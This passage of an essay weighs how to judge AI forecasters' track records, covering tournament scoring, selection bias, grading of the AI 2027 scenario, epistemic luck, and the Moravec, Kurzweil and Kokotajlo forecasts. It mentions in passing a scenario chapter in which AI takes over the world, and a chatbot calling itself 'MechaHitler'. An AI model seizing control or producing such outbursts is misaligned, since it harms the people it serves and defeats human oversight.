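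| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results were not independent, because better language models produced gains on all of these tests. A forecaster who didn't see those improvements coming was bound to be surprised several times by one development. If the results had been independent, an observer could have multiplied the ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) to get odds of about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive.

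Suppose that everyone who expected an Olympiad gold also expected the other three results, since a system able to win gold would probably do well on easier tests too. Then the chance of all four happening was the same as the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities is 3.7 for all four results together and for the Olympiad alone, so the other three results add nothing to the comparison.

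The right ratio depends on how closely each group thought the results were linked, which can't be worked out from the four separate probabilities. It is probably much nearer to 3.7 than to 65. An observer who began by trusting the superforecasters five times as much, because of their earlier record, would favor the experts by 13 to 1 if the ratio were 65, but would still slightly favor the superforecasters if it were 3.7.

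Looking only at the AI questions can also mislead. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and on those questions the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance.

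Members of the public did far worse than superforecasters or experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the scores did distinguish people with some forecasting skill from people without it. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

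The institute says the simple rules did well partly because of which questions were chosen. Many were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule therefore has the same advantage as a forecaster who always gives catastrophes a 0% chance, and its good score is not evidence of knowledge about pandemics or AI.

The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose views on long-run dangers deserve trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who think the danger from AI is high nor people who think it is low can therefore claim support from the better forecasters in this tournament.

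A correlation near zero may mean that skill at short-range forecasting is unrelated to judgment about the distant future, or that 38 questions measured that skill too roughly to show a connection. Thirty-six independent questions are barely enough to distinguish someone who says 70% from someone who says 50%. Most participants probably differed by less than that, and the questions they answered were not fully independent.

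One unusually informative question in the tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds will shift toward the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, they will shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of 99/91, or about 1.09.

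### Who chooses the predictions

The tournament's participants all faced questions that someone else had chosen in advance. Most public arguments about track records use lists of predictions that a critic or an admirer put together afterward, and how the list was made can matter more than what is on it.

Suppose a reliable thinker is wrong about 10% of the time and an unreliable one about 30%, and that each has made a hundred claims. If an observer draws five claims at random and all five are wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.3⁵/0.1⁵, or 243 to 1 in favor of the thinker being unreliable. Now suppose a critic searches all hundred claims and publishes five errors. The unreliable thinker is almost certain to have made at least five, but the reliable one has a 98% chance of having done so too. The ratio is then about 1.02, so the five published errors are almost no evidence of which kind of thinker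 made them.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, faced this problem in 2022 when he published a list of Yudkowsky's past errors on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had recently written an essay that Garfinkel read as saying humanity was virtually certain to die soon, and Garfinkel thought many readers were adopting this view out of respect for its author. His argument was roughly this:

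1. How much weight someone's probabilities deserve depends partly on how well their earlier ones held up.
2. At each stage of his career, Yudkowsky made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology. As a young man he thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and he was later very confident that AI would take off suddenly.
3. His current estimate of the risk from AI is a prediction of the same kind.
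4. So, although he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone, his estimate deserves no more weight than that of other established researchers.

The second premise drew the most natural objection, that anyone who has written so much for so long will have made some embarrassing predictions. Garfinkel had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked. He wrote after the discussion that he had first meant to make a stronger claim, that these were the main beliefs guiding Yudkowsky's work at each stage. He dropped it because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

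The argument needs that stronger claim. If a person has made only four or five central predictions in their career, a list of them is nearly complete, and several errors among them are serious evidence. A list selected from hundreds of opinions shows very little. Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly argued for his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved, and that one example, about the coherence arguments Yudkowsky used to predict how advanced AI would behave, might not belong on the list.

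Garfinkel kept the nanotechnology example, though some readers had compared citing it to digging up a silly school essay. He answered that few young people conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it, and that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

Another researcher disputed the first premise. He argued that people who break new ground have to make large claims before the evidence is in, so a mixed record is unavoidable. Many others have no comparable list of errors only because they never said anything bold enough to be badly wrong. Judging people by such lists would reward those who say little or repeat what the people around them already think. He also suspected that hindsight bias leads readers who now find the early arguments about AI risk obvious to underestimate how hard it was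 to think of them.

Garfinkel replied that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is. That seems right for judging probabilities, and what people should do depends greatly on whether the risk is 5% or 99%. But the other researcher's point still stands for a reader deciding which ideas to study, because one important idea that others had missed can outweigh several bad predictions.

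People also disagreed about what counts as a track record. Yudkowsky had claimed that events had supported his views more than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated how suddenly AI would advance. A critic objected that such claims are too vague to score and that only recorded probabilities make a track record. When the same critic welcomed Garfinkel's list, a reader complained of a double standard, because Garfinkel's examples were no more exact. The critic answered that if someone boasts about anticipating events, it is fair to point out their errors, even if nobody can score them. That is a reasonable reply to a boast, but the errors still don't measure how reliable Yudkowsky is.

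Selection can even make a field seem to have overestimated AI when it underestimated it, or the reverse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public statements, found that most of the predictions it evaluated about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the collection marked as false "in the relevant sense". The collection also notes that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

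Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the opposite conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026, largely from surveys and a forecasting panel. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by his account only slightly, because what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

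Todd included his own forecasts, which erred in the same direction. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. The two accounts cover different periods, but differences in who made the predictions explain much of the conflict between them. People who volunteer public forecasts about AI are unusual, while panel members have to answer every question they are given.

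The same group of forecasters can overestimate AI progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A critic who quoted only one of these results could make the respondents seem too optimistic or too cautious about AI progress, depending on which one they chose.

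### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters who grade their own predictions choose both which ones to grade and what marks to give. In the most detailed example, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario's claims about 2025 in early 2026. The scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It describes, stage by stage, how AI might automate programming and then develop into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, during 2027.

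AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means events kept to the schedule, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The group put the overall pace at about 0.65. If that continued, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

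The figure of 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The group instead averaged within each category first, because it considered computing power less important than what AI systems can do, and got results between 58% and 66%. It reported all these figures, put a less flattering one in the headline, and published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results so that readers who disagree with the weights can change them.

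Single items were open to dispute as well:

- **Software faults:** the scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% at the start. The group recorded a best score of 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credited the same model with 80% and a later one with 82%, and called the prediction "remarkably close". Companies sometimes publish a second, higher score for which a model uses more computation, which may explain the difference.
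- **Length of tasks:** METR, a research organization, measures how long a programming task AI can complete, by the time a skilled person would need. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of one forecast from the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had actually published, which contained an error.
- **Money:** OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but leading companies in the scenario had got there by June.
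- **Speeding up research:** the scenario also predicted how much AI would accelerate the development of software for AI. This item had the worst mark, a pace of about 17%.

A critic focused on the last item, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Members of the group replied that the mark was misleading. After they published the scenario, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. They said AI's contribution had grown during the year about as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Their defense is fair about the speed of change, but it also means they misjudged how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario, and a mistake about the present is arguably worse for a forecaster than one about the speed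 of change.

The scenario's descriptive claims were more open to interpretation. The group judged most of them on pace, including the claim that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. It admitted that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not three to nine months ahead as in the scenario. The scenario also predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as some chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The group listed this as a possible counterexample but was unsure whether it counted, since users had partly provoked it. One reader asked how the group could grade its claim about the leading company without saying which company was in the lead.

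Even if the 65% pace were measured perfectly fairly, it would not be a likelihood ratio. Computing one requires the probabilities that the authors and a rival each gave to every result, and a scenario describes one possible future without attaching probabilities to its steps. The authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were later. They therefore already thought events would more likely than not run behind the scenario, and should have expected a pace roughly like this, somewhat below 100%.

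The grades also cover only the part of the scenario that its critics dispute least. One commentator has argued that people who expect an explosion in AI capability and people who expect slow, complicated change make much the same predictions until AI can do nearly everything people can. If both sides would have given the events of 2025 similar probabilities, the ratio of those probabilities is close to 1 and the results favor neither side. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought this argument went too far. He expected useful evidence to appear earlier, though he agreed that it might not be obvious. But his group wrote in early 2026 that it would probably be hard to be confident by the end of the year about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

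The grade has since risen. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revenue had overtaken the scenario, which, as Todd notes, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The authors also changed their own forecasts. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because METR's measurements were rising faster than they had assumed. By August it was November 2027, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Brendan Halstead and Lifland worked through the same record and made the same assumption, but their medians were January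 2029 and January 2030, respectively.

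## Being right by luck or for the wrong reasons

A likelihood ratio favors the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened, regardless of her reasons, so it can favor someone who was right by accident. A stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day. A woman who looks at it at one of those moments, with no reason to suspect it has stopped, forms a true belief about the time. But she doesn't know the time, and she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later. This is an example of *epistemic luck*, in which a belief is true, but not because of how the person formed it.

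Such cases became a central problem in philosophy after Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) used two of them against a common definition of knowledge. Under that definition, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good enough grounds for believing it. Gettier assumed that good grounds can support a false belief, and that anyone who validly deduces a conclusion from a well-grounded belief has good grounds for the conclusion too.

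In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

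### Luck in the evidence and luck in the belief

Luck in getting evidence does not make a belief any worse. A journalist who happens to sit next to a chip engineer on a train may learn that a new factory is a year late. She was lucky to get the evidence, but the belief she bases on it is as good as if she had tracked the engineer down. In *Epistemic Luck*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that several kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge, including *evidential* luck, which is luck in the evidence someone happens to have. Knowledge is ruled out by *veritic* luck, which is being lucky that one's belief is true, given that evidence, as the woman looking at the stopped clock is.

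Pritchard tests for veritic luck with a *safety* condition, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. He judges "easily" by how little would have had to change, not by probability. If someone holds one of a million lottery tickets and believes it has lost, she is almost certainly right. Pritchard still counts her belief as unsafe, because only a few numbered balls would have had to fall differently for it to be false. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes this, on the ground that talking about what could easily have happened has no advantage over talking about probabilities.

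Pritchard (2012) compares safety with a rival condition, *sensitivity*, under which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. A belief based on the stopped clock fails this test too, because the clock would have shown the same time at any hour. A commentator who predicts a breakthrough every January also fails it in the year she is right, because she would have made the same prediction if no breakthrough were coming.

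A belief can be safe without resulting from the believer's skill. Suppose a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the heating to match each reading. His beliefs about the temperature are always true, but not because of any ability of his. According to Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard came to think that safety was not enough for knowledge and added a second condition, that knowledge must arise from the person's own ability. Something similar sometimes happens in forecasting. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the steady doubling of computer power had become an industry standard, and that companies had to keep up with it or lose business. Anyone who extrapolated the trend was right partly because companies were working to keep it going.

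### False premises, bad inferences and guesses

People often use "right for the wrong reasons" to describe several different faults. Suppose three people predicted in 2022 that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Anna believed a rumor that a company had already secretly built such a system. The rumor was false, but her conclusion followed from it. Boris knew that AI was getting better at school mathematics, and inferred that it would win every human contest within three years. Clara chose her prediction by tossing a coin.

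All three were right, but they deserve different treatment next time. Anna reasons well but needs better sources, so her forecasts may be reliable on a subject she knows. Boris will keep making the same leap in reasoning even with good information. Teaching Clara about mathematics or AI won't improve her forecasts until she stops making them by tossing coins. The prediction alone doesn't show which of these faults a forecaster has, so an observer has to ask for the reasons before the result is known, when the forecaster is less tempted to improve them.

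### How many lucky records a crowd produces

Guessing is the easiest of these faults to overlook, because a large group of guessers will almost always include some with excellent records. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer five even-odds questions, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 of them will. Those 31 will look like skilled forecasters to anyone who hears only from them.

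Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have real skill and answer such questions correctly 80% of the time. About six or seven of them will get all five right, along with about 31 of the 980 who guess. More than four in five of the people with perfect records will therefore still be guessers. A second round of five questions is very useful because the guessers have to be lucky again. Only about one of them will still have a perfect record, along with about two of the skilled forecasters.

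This assumes the questions are independent, which the AI questions in the 2022 tournament were not. If all five questions depend on whether AI progress is fast, and each of the 1,000 people guesses "fast" or "slow" at random, about 500 will get every question right.

Since questions about AI take years to resolve, an observer also has to look for signs of insight in an old forecast. One is that the forecaster got the intermediate steps right, because each step was another chance to be wrong. Another is that events came about by the mechanism she described. The best is success on later questions, particularly ones where her theory and a simple guess would give different answers.

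### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec estimated when AI would arrive from the price of computing power. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

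The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computers and concluded that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecasting looks impressive given how fast AI has advanced in the 2020s, but his estimates changed over the years, as he recorded in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

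| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
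| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec thought that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". His early dates depended on spending that never happened, so their failure does not refute his estimate of the computing power needed. But an admirer who quotes only his 1998 article leaves out the earlier dates that turned out wrong.

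When computing power grows exponentially, forecasters can disagree enormously about how much is needed and still name similar dates. The date Moravec gave in 1998 was therefore less fragile than the calculation behind it. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the article, thought that the brain might need 100 times as much computing power as Moravec had allowed. Computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and at that pace an error of that size would delay the date by less than seven years. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, assumed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020.

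Moravec's argument is weakest in its step from hardware to intelligence. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because computing power was the obstacle. Those researchers believed that progress in their own fields depended on how much knowledge their programs contained. Moravec answered that intuition requires vast knowledge as well as fast machines, but that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress.

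Moravec's own figures give Hanson some support. Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough for a human mind by about 2008, but that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. AI companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model. If computing power had been the only obstacle, a rich enough buyer could have had human-level AI well before the 2020s.

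Moravec foresaw one important step, in which large computers would train programs on huge sets of examples and the results would then be copied to many smaller machines. But he expected commercial robots to drive progress, and in his reply to Sandberg he said that more specialized methods seemed much better for robots than neural nets, which today's leading AI systems are built on. In 1998 he expected machines to reach the hardest human skills, such as hand-eye coordination, within about fifty years. That forecast is still open, and he never said that AI would match people at everything in the 2020s.

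Kurzweil came closer on the mechanism, since he predicted that massively parallel neural nets would be in wide use by 2019. In the same sentence, he wrongly predicted the wide use of genetic algorithms, programs that improve by imitating natural selection. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an outside grading of his predictions, thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. This is odd for someone known for extrapolating hardware trends, and it suggests that his correct predictions about software owed more to other knowledge than to those trends.

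### Kokotajlo's history of the future

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) contains many more steps to check. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He posted the result in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, and said he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. The table compares some of his predictions with events, drawing mostly on an interview in which he and the journalist Clara Collier reviewed them, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

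| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's yearly revenue passed $2 billion |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | The controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
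| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship help divide the internet into separate political territories | This mostly did not happen |
| 2025 | Developers improve AI by letting it run longer and by organizing models into "bureaucracies" | Models that reason at length and teams of AI agents became common |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and the same technique produces useful agents | An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and agents came from training on math, coding and web research |
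| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | They did |

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 more carefully, marking 19 as completely right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share marked completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. These grades are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader listed the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss.

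The pattern of Kokotajlo's hits and misses is some evidence of insight. The grader thought his technical claims had done better than his claims about society. Kokotajlo also had better grounds for the technical claims. He told Collier that he had looked at existing models and asked what the obvious next step was. A program that predicts text can be trained to hold a conversation, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such programs can check one another's work. Developers took these steps in roughly that order, which could not easily have been different because each step builds on the one before. The steps could have come at other times, though, and Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the dates.

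How much credit Kokotajlo deserves also depends on how surprising his story was in 2021. He has recalled that it seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was about right. If so, its success shows that a small group understood where the technology was going, and is weaker evidence that he understood it better than the rest of them. He may have been lucky to belong to that group, but this was evidential luck, which is harmless. He is unlikely to have been just the lucky one among many guessers, because hardly anyone else had published a forecast in this much detail. Kokotajlo challenged any future critic of his errors to produce a forecast from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

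*What 2026 looks like* left out Kokotajlo's most important prediction. He explained in a later comment on the story that his median date for transformative AI had been around 2029, and that in his unfinished chapter on 2027, AI took over the world. He added that many readers who expected such AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published chapters plausible. He had relied mainly on Cotra for the falling cost of computing, and her median was 2050. The story's accuracy up to 2026 therefore does little to show which of these long-run views is right, just as the events of 2025 did little to show whether *AI 2027* or its critics were right.

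*AI 2027* is a test of whether the earlier success carries over to later questions. AI Futures Project found that events in 2025 mostly followed the scenario, but more slowly. When Collier asked how much the earlier success should raise her trust in the new scenario, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thought *AI 2027* was easier to get right in one way, because it covered fewer years, and harder in another, because it included more technological revolutions.

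### Can a partly wrong theory deserve credit?

Kokotajlo was wrong that games would produce useful agents, and Moravec was wrong about who would pay for the hardware. It may seem to follow that their successes were lucky. The objection to this runs as follows:

1. Any theory detailed enough to predict the course of AI will contain some false claims.
2. If a single false claim made a true prediction lucky, no forecaster could ever earn credit for one.
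3. But some theories with false parts predict reliably. Newton's theory of gravity is false in places, and astronomers still use it to predict eclipses.
4. So a false claim makes a success lucky only if the prediction depended on it.

In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52. His premise is false, but he still seems to know that he has enough handouts, because a small error in the count could not have changed the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists such "beneficial falsehoods" among the controversial cases. One proposed repair to the definition of knowledge therefore rules out only false grounds that are essential to the conclusion. Smith's belief about the job fails that test, because without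 the false belief that Jones will be hired, he has no reason to think that whoever is hired has ten coins.

The objection is right, but it is easy to abuse. Kokotajlo's premise is false if it was that training on games would produce agents, but true if it was that developers would take a model trained on text and train it further, by trial and error, to carry out tasks. The broader version is in the 2021 text, and the prediction of useful assistants does not depend on the game Diplomacy, so he deserves most of the credit. But a sympathetic reader who knows the result can nearly always find some broader version of a theory that was true. The defense is much stronger if the forecaster said beforehand which premises mattered. Otherwise, a critic can still check the broader version's other predictions.

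### Luck and blame

Luck raises a different problem when people blame one another for decisions. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than one who gets home safely, even if both took the same risk with the same care. But people seem to deserve blame only for what they control, and the two drivers controlled the same things, so they should deserve equal blame. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in two 1976 papers, both called "Moral Luck".

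Nagel argued that luck affects much more than results. A man who would have served the Nazis may have led a harmless life because he moved to Argentina in 1930. People do not choose the situations that test them, and they do not fully choose their characters either, so a judge who discounts everything due to luck may find nothing left to blame. Nagel did not claim to have a solution. His point about situations also applies to AI companies. A careless company whose models are too weak to do damage may look more responsible than a slightly less careless one with the most powerful model.

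Williams was more interested in how people judge their own choices. He imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams thought that only success could justify that choice, and that nobody can be sure of success in advance. He distinguished two ways to fail. If an injury on the voyage prevents Gauguin from painting, he never finds out whether he was right to go. If he arrives, paints, and turns out to have no gift, the project itself has failed and he was wrong to go.

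A researcher who joins an AI company to make it safer takes a similar gamble. If the company goes bankrupt in her first month, her belief that she could change it from within remains untested. If she stays for years and the managers ignore everything she recommends, that belief was false, and she has more reason to regret acting on it. The belief may still have been reasonable when she joined.

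## Reliable methods and responsible conduct as rival standards

The researcher who joined an AI company to make it safer may have had good reason to think she could change it, even though she was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief reasonable, or *justified*. Under *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Under *responsibilism*, we should judge a reasoner by intellectual conduct and character, such as care, fairness and openness. A reliabilist would ask how often people who form beliefs the way she did turn out to be right, while a responsibilist would ask whether she looked into the company properly and listened to people who doubted her plan.

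### Goldman's reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) pointed out that a belief can be unjustified even when the person holding it can't doubt it, or when it can't be false. During the Watergate scandal, someone in awe of the presidency might have been unable to doubt Richard Nixon, but that didn't justify trusting him. Similarly, a man who believes a difficult mathematical truth because of confused reasoning isn't justified in believing it, even though it couldn't be false.

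Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Someone who sees an animal from thirty yards is more justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Reliable processes sometimes fail, so a justified belief can be false.

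Under this theory, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it can't defend it. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence. The four procedural standards are more demanding because they require reasoners to show their grounds.

Goldman added two refinements that matter for forecasters. First, he required only that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when the premises are true, because even perfect reasoning may lead from false premises to false conclusions. The premises must also be justified. The second refinement came from the example of Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia as a child and that his memories of being seven are invented. Jones has every reason to trust them but keeps believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman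 thought these beliefs were unjustified because Jones ignored evidence that should have made him give them up. He therefore tentatively added that a belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable process, such as thinking through evidence they already had, that would have led them to drop it.

Goldman admitted in a note that a series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. If each of seven independent steps in an argument holds 90% of the time, all seven hold only about 48% of the time. His theory would still count the conclusion as justified. He replied that he was describing people's ordinary idea of justification, which they had formed without noticing this problem. Anyone who judges a long argument about AI by its reliability should therefore check the reliability of the whole chain as well as each step.

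### Responsibilism

In *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987), the philosopher Lorraine Code begins with a North American who rents a car in Britain, drives on the right and causes an accident. The courts will not excuse him for not knowing the rule, because drivers have a responsibility to know it. Code applies the same idea to scientists who told people living near nuclear test sites that they had nothing to fear. She thinks it is irresponsible to make such a claim without first investigating adequately.

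Code wanted philosophers to pay less attention to finished beliefs and more to the people who form them and how they form them. She did not think sincerity was enough, since responsible claims have to come from attempts to find out how things really are. She also thought people acquire knowledge together. Koggel (2016), in *The Epistemological and the Moral/Political in Epistemic Responsibility*, contrasts this with traditional philosophy's solitary knower, and notes that in her later books Code largely drops the language of virtue and asks how power affects who is believed.

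Later responsibilists disagree about whether good intellectual character has to lead to the truth. In *Epistemic Virtue and Doxastic Responsibility* (1993), James Montmarquet describes intellectual virtues, such as impartiality and intellectual courage, as qualities that someone who wants the truth would want to have. He thinks they would still be virtues in a world where they led people astray. Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) is closer to reliabilism, because she thinks a virtue requires both a good motive and reliable success in achieving that motive's aim. In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), Jason Baehr bases the virtues on what makes someone a good person intellectually, above all caring about truth and understanding.

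### The clairvoyant and the deceived thinker

Philosophers test the two views on cases in which a person is reliable but not responsible, or the reverse. *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (Zalabardo 2006) examines the best-known case against reliabilism, invented by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City.

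Norman's belief comes from a reliable process, so a simple reliabilist has to call it justified. BonJour thought it was unjustified, since Norman has no reason to think it true. Goldman's second refinement doesn't clearly help the reliabilist, because Norman, unlike Jones, has no evidence against his belief. A responsibilist can say that Norman should have wondered where such a belief came from before accepting it.

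Zalabardo doubts that the case refutes reliabilism. Most people are convinced that clairvoyance doesn't exist, and if they can't set that conviction aside for the story, they may judge Norman as they would a real person who trusted a psychic hunch. Familiar examples can mislead in the opposite direction. Alicia seems to know that a train is coming when she sees it approach the platform, but readers may be assuming that she has good reason to trust her eyesight.

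The commenter who gave an AI a 30% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad could offer only an intuition in support, which is a little like Norman's position. But BonJour stipulates that Norman's clairvoyance is reliable, and nobody knows whether the commenter's intuition was.

In the opposite case, a careful thinker uses processes that have become unreliable without her knowledge. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) imagine a demon who corrupts people's perception, memory and reasoning. Everything seems to the victims just as it would if their minds were working properly. Lehrer and Cohen argue that the victims' beliefs are as well justified as anyone's, because justification is "an evaluation of how well one has pursued one's epistemic goals".

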